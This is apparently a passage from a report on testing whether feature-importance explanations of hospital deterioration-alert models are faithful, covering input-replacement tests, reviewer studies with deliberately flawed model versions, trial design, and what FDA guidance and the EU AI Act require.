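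For each alert, the software replaces the three listed inputs with the comparison patient's values and reruns the model. It then does the same with three inputs chosen at random. Suppose the alert turns off 70% of the time with the listed inputs and 45% of the time with random ones. The list is informative, but it is wrong for the 30% of alerts that stay on when its inputs are replaced. Testing the listed inputs takes only one extra run per alert, so the display could do it live and withhold the list when the alert stays on.

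Overlapping inputs, such as the current saturation and its 24-hour minimum, have to change together. Developers should also repeat the test with another realistic replacement rule, because in Yeo and colleagues' experiments the choice of rule changed which method scored best.

The FDA scientists' consistency test changes the input but not the model. Developers should also retrain the model, say 20 times on different samples of patients, and see how often the top factor in the explanation for the same patient changes. A change is not a reason to reject the explanation method, since each explanation may be faithful to its own version of the model. Developers should repeat the replacement test whenever a new version is put into use.

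Comparing patient groups takes more data than the published benchmarks suggest. If fidelity scores vary as much as LIME's did in the Caesarean data, developers need about 145 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05. A small hospital may not have that many alerts for patients on dialysis. If it doesn't, their result should be marked as unknown on the scorecard.

**Clinicians record their expectations first.** Before seeing the explanation's list, they read the patient's record and write down which findings worry them and which inputs the model should ignore. This makes it harder to find a medical reason for whatever the list contains, as researchers did when they described an HbA1c of 5.5% as "persisting hyperglycemia". Some of the lists should come from other patients with similar conditions. If clinicians rate those as highly as the patients' own lists, their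 ratings are weak evidence of whether the explanation fits the patient.

Disagreements at this stage are worth investigating. If a list names length of stay and no clinician expected it, developers can change only the length of stay and run the model again. If the estimate changes, the model uses length of stay. If it doesn't, the explanation may be wrong, or another input may carry the same information.

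Developers can test explanations by training extra versions of the model with deliberate flaws, such as relying on how often staff took readings. Reviewers then examine explanations from flawed and normal versions without knowing which is which. The results should separate cases where the explanation didn't show the flaw from cases where reviewers didn't recognise it. If the flaw appears in 80% of the explanations and reviewers recognise it in half of those, they catch it 40% of the time. Improving the explanation method could raise that to at most 50%, so training the reviewers would help more. Clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment often failed to recognise flaws that the explanations showed.

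Versions without planted flaws are necessary because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every flaw. The number of planted flaws also matters, because reviewers who find ten out of ten could still be missing up to 26% of similar flaws, at 95% confidence.

**The explanation should be tested in a trial that includes wrong predictions.** The trial should randomly assign clinicians to see either the estimate alone or the estimate with its explanation, and report results separately for correct and wrong predictions. Suppose explanations improve decisions by 5 percentage points when the model is right and worsen them by 6 when it is wrong. In a trial where 80% of predictions are correct, explanations would improve decisions by 2.8 points overall. On a ward where only 20% of alerts are correct, they would worsen decisions by 3.8 points. If the display also shows explanations for low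 estimates, the trial should include patients who deteriorated after a low estimate.

Starting with simulated cases is safer, because clinicians' mistakes can't hurt anyone. But simulations can't show how staff behave at the end of a night shift or after hundreds of false alarms, so a hospital would still need to monitor decisions once the explanation display is in use.

### What the rules require

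Neither FDA's current guidance on decision support software nor the EU AI Act requires developers to prove that an explanation is faithful.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on which software is not regulated as a medical device. Such software must meet four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not rely primarily on them. FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by stating the intended use, identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output include relevant patient information, such as missing or unexpected values.

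One of the guidance's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails the review criterion partly because clinicians have no information about the key variables that influenced its suggestions. The guidance's recommendations include no test of whether the variables in a SHAP list, which might appear to provide this information, are the ones the model used. An unfaithful list would defeat the purpose of independent review.

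A better explanation would not exempt the ward model from FDA's device requirements. FDA classifies software as a device if it analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration, in part because it supports urgent decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA webinar (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives a similar example of a tool that predicts cardiovascular events. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if the tool estimates future risk from familiar inputs such as smoking and blood pressure. If it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it fails the review criterion, because clinicians under time pressure are more likely to follow the software without checking. The guidance does not set out what developers of device software must prove.

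According to Günther and colleagues, Article 13 of Europe's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them professionally, such as hospitals, to understand the output and use it properly. The instructions must include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining the output. An explanation that misled a hospital about the output might breach the transparency duty, but the article specifies no fidelity metric or minimum score.

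The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028. They may change again, since the European Commission has proposed that the high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

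Article 86, the European Union's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), separately entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them and of the main elements of the decision. However, it covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, so it would not cover a ward model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The right also concerns the decision, which a hospital could explain truthfully without describing the model's computation.

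Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers meet Article 13. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that providers will rely on, and these could include a test of faithfulness. A hospital that can run a vendor's model on altered records can do the replacement test itself, but it would need the vendor's help to retrain the model or plant flaws in it.
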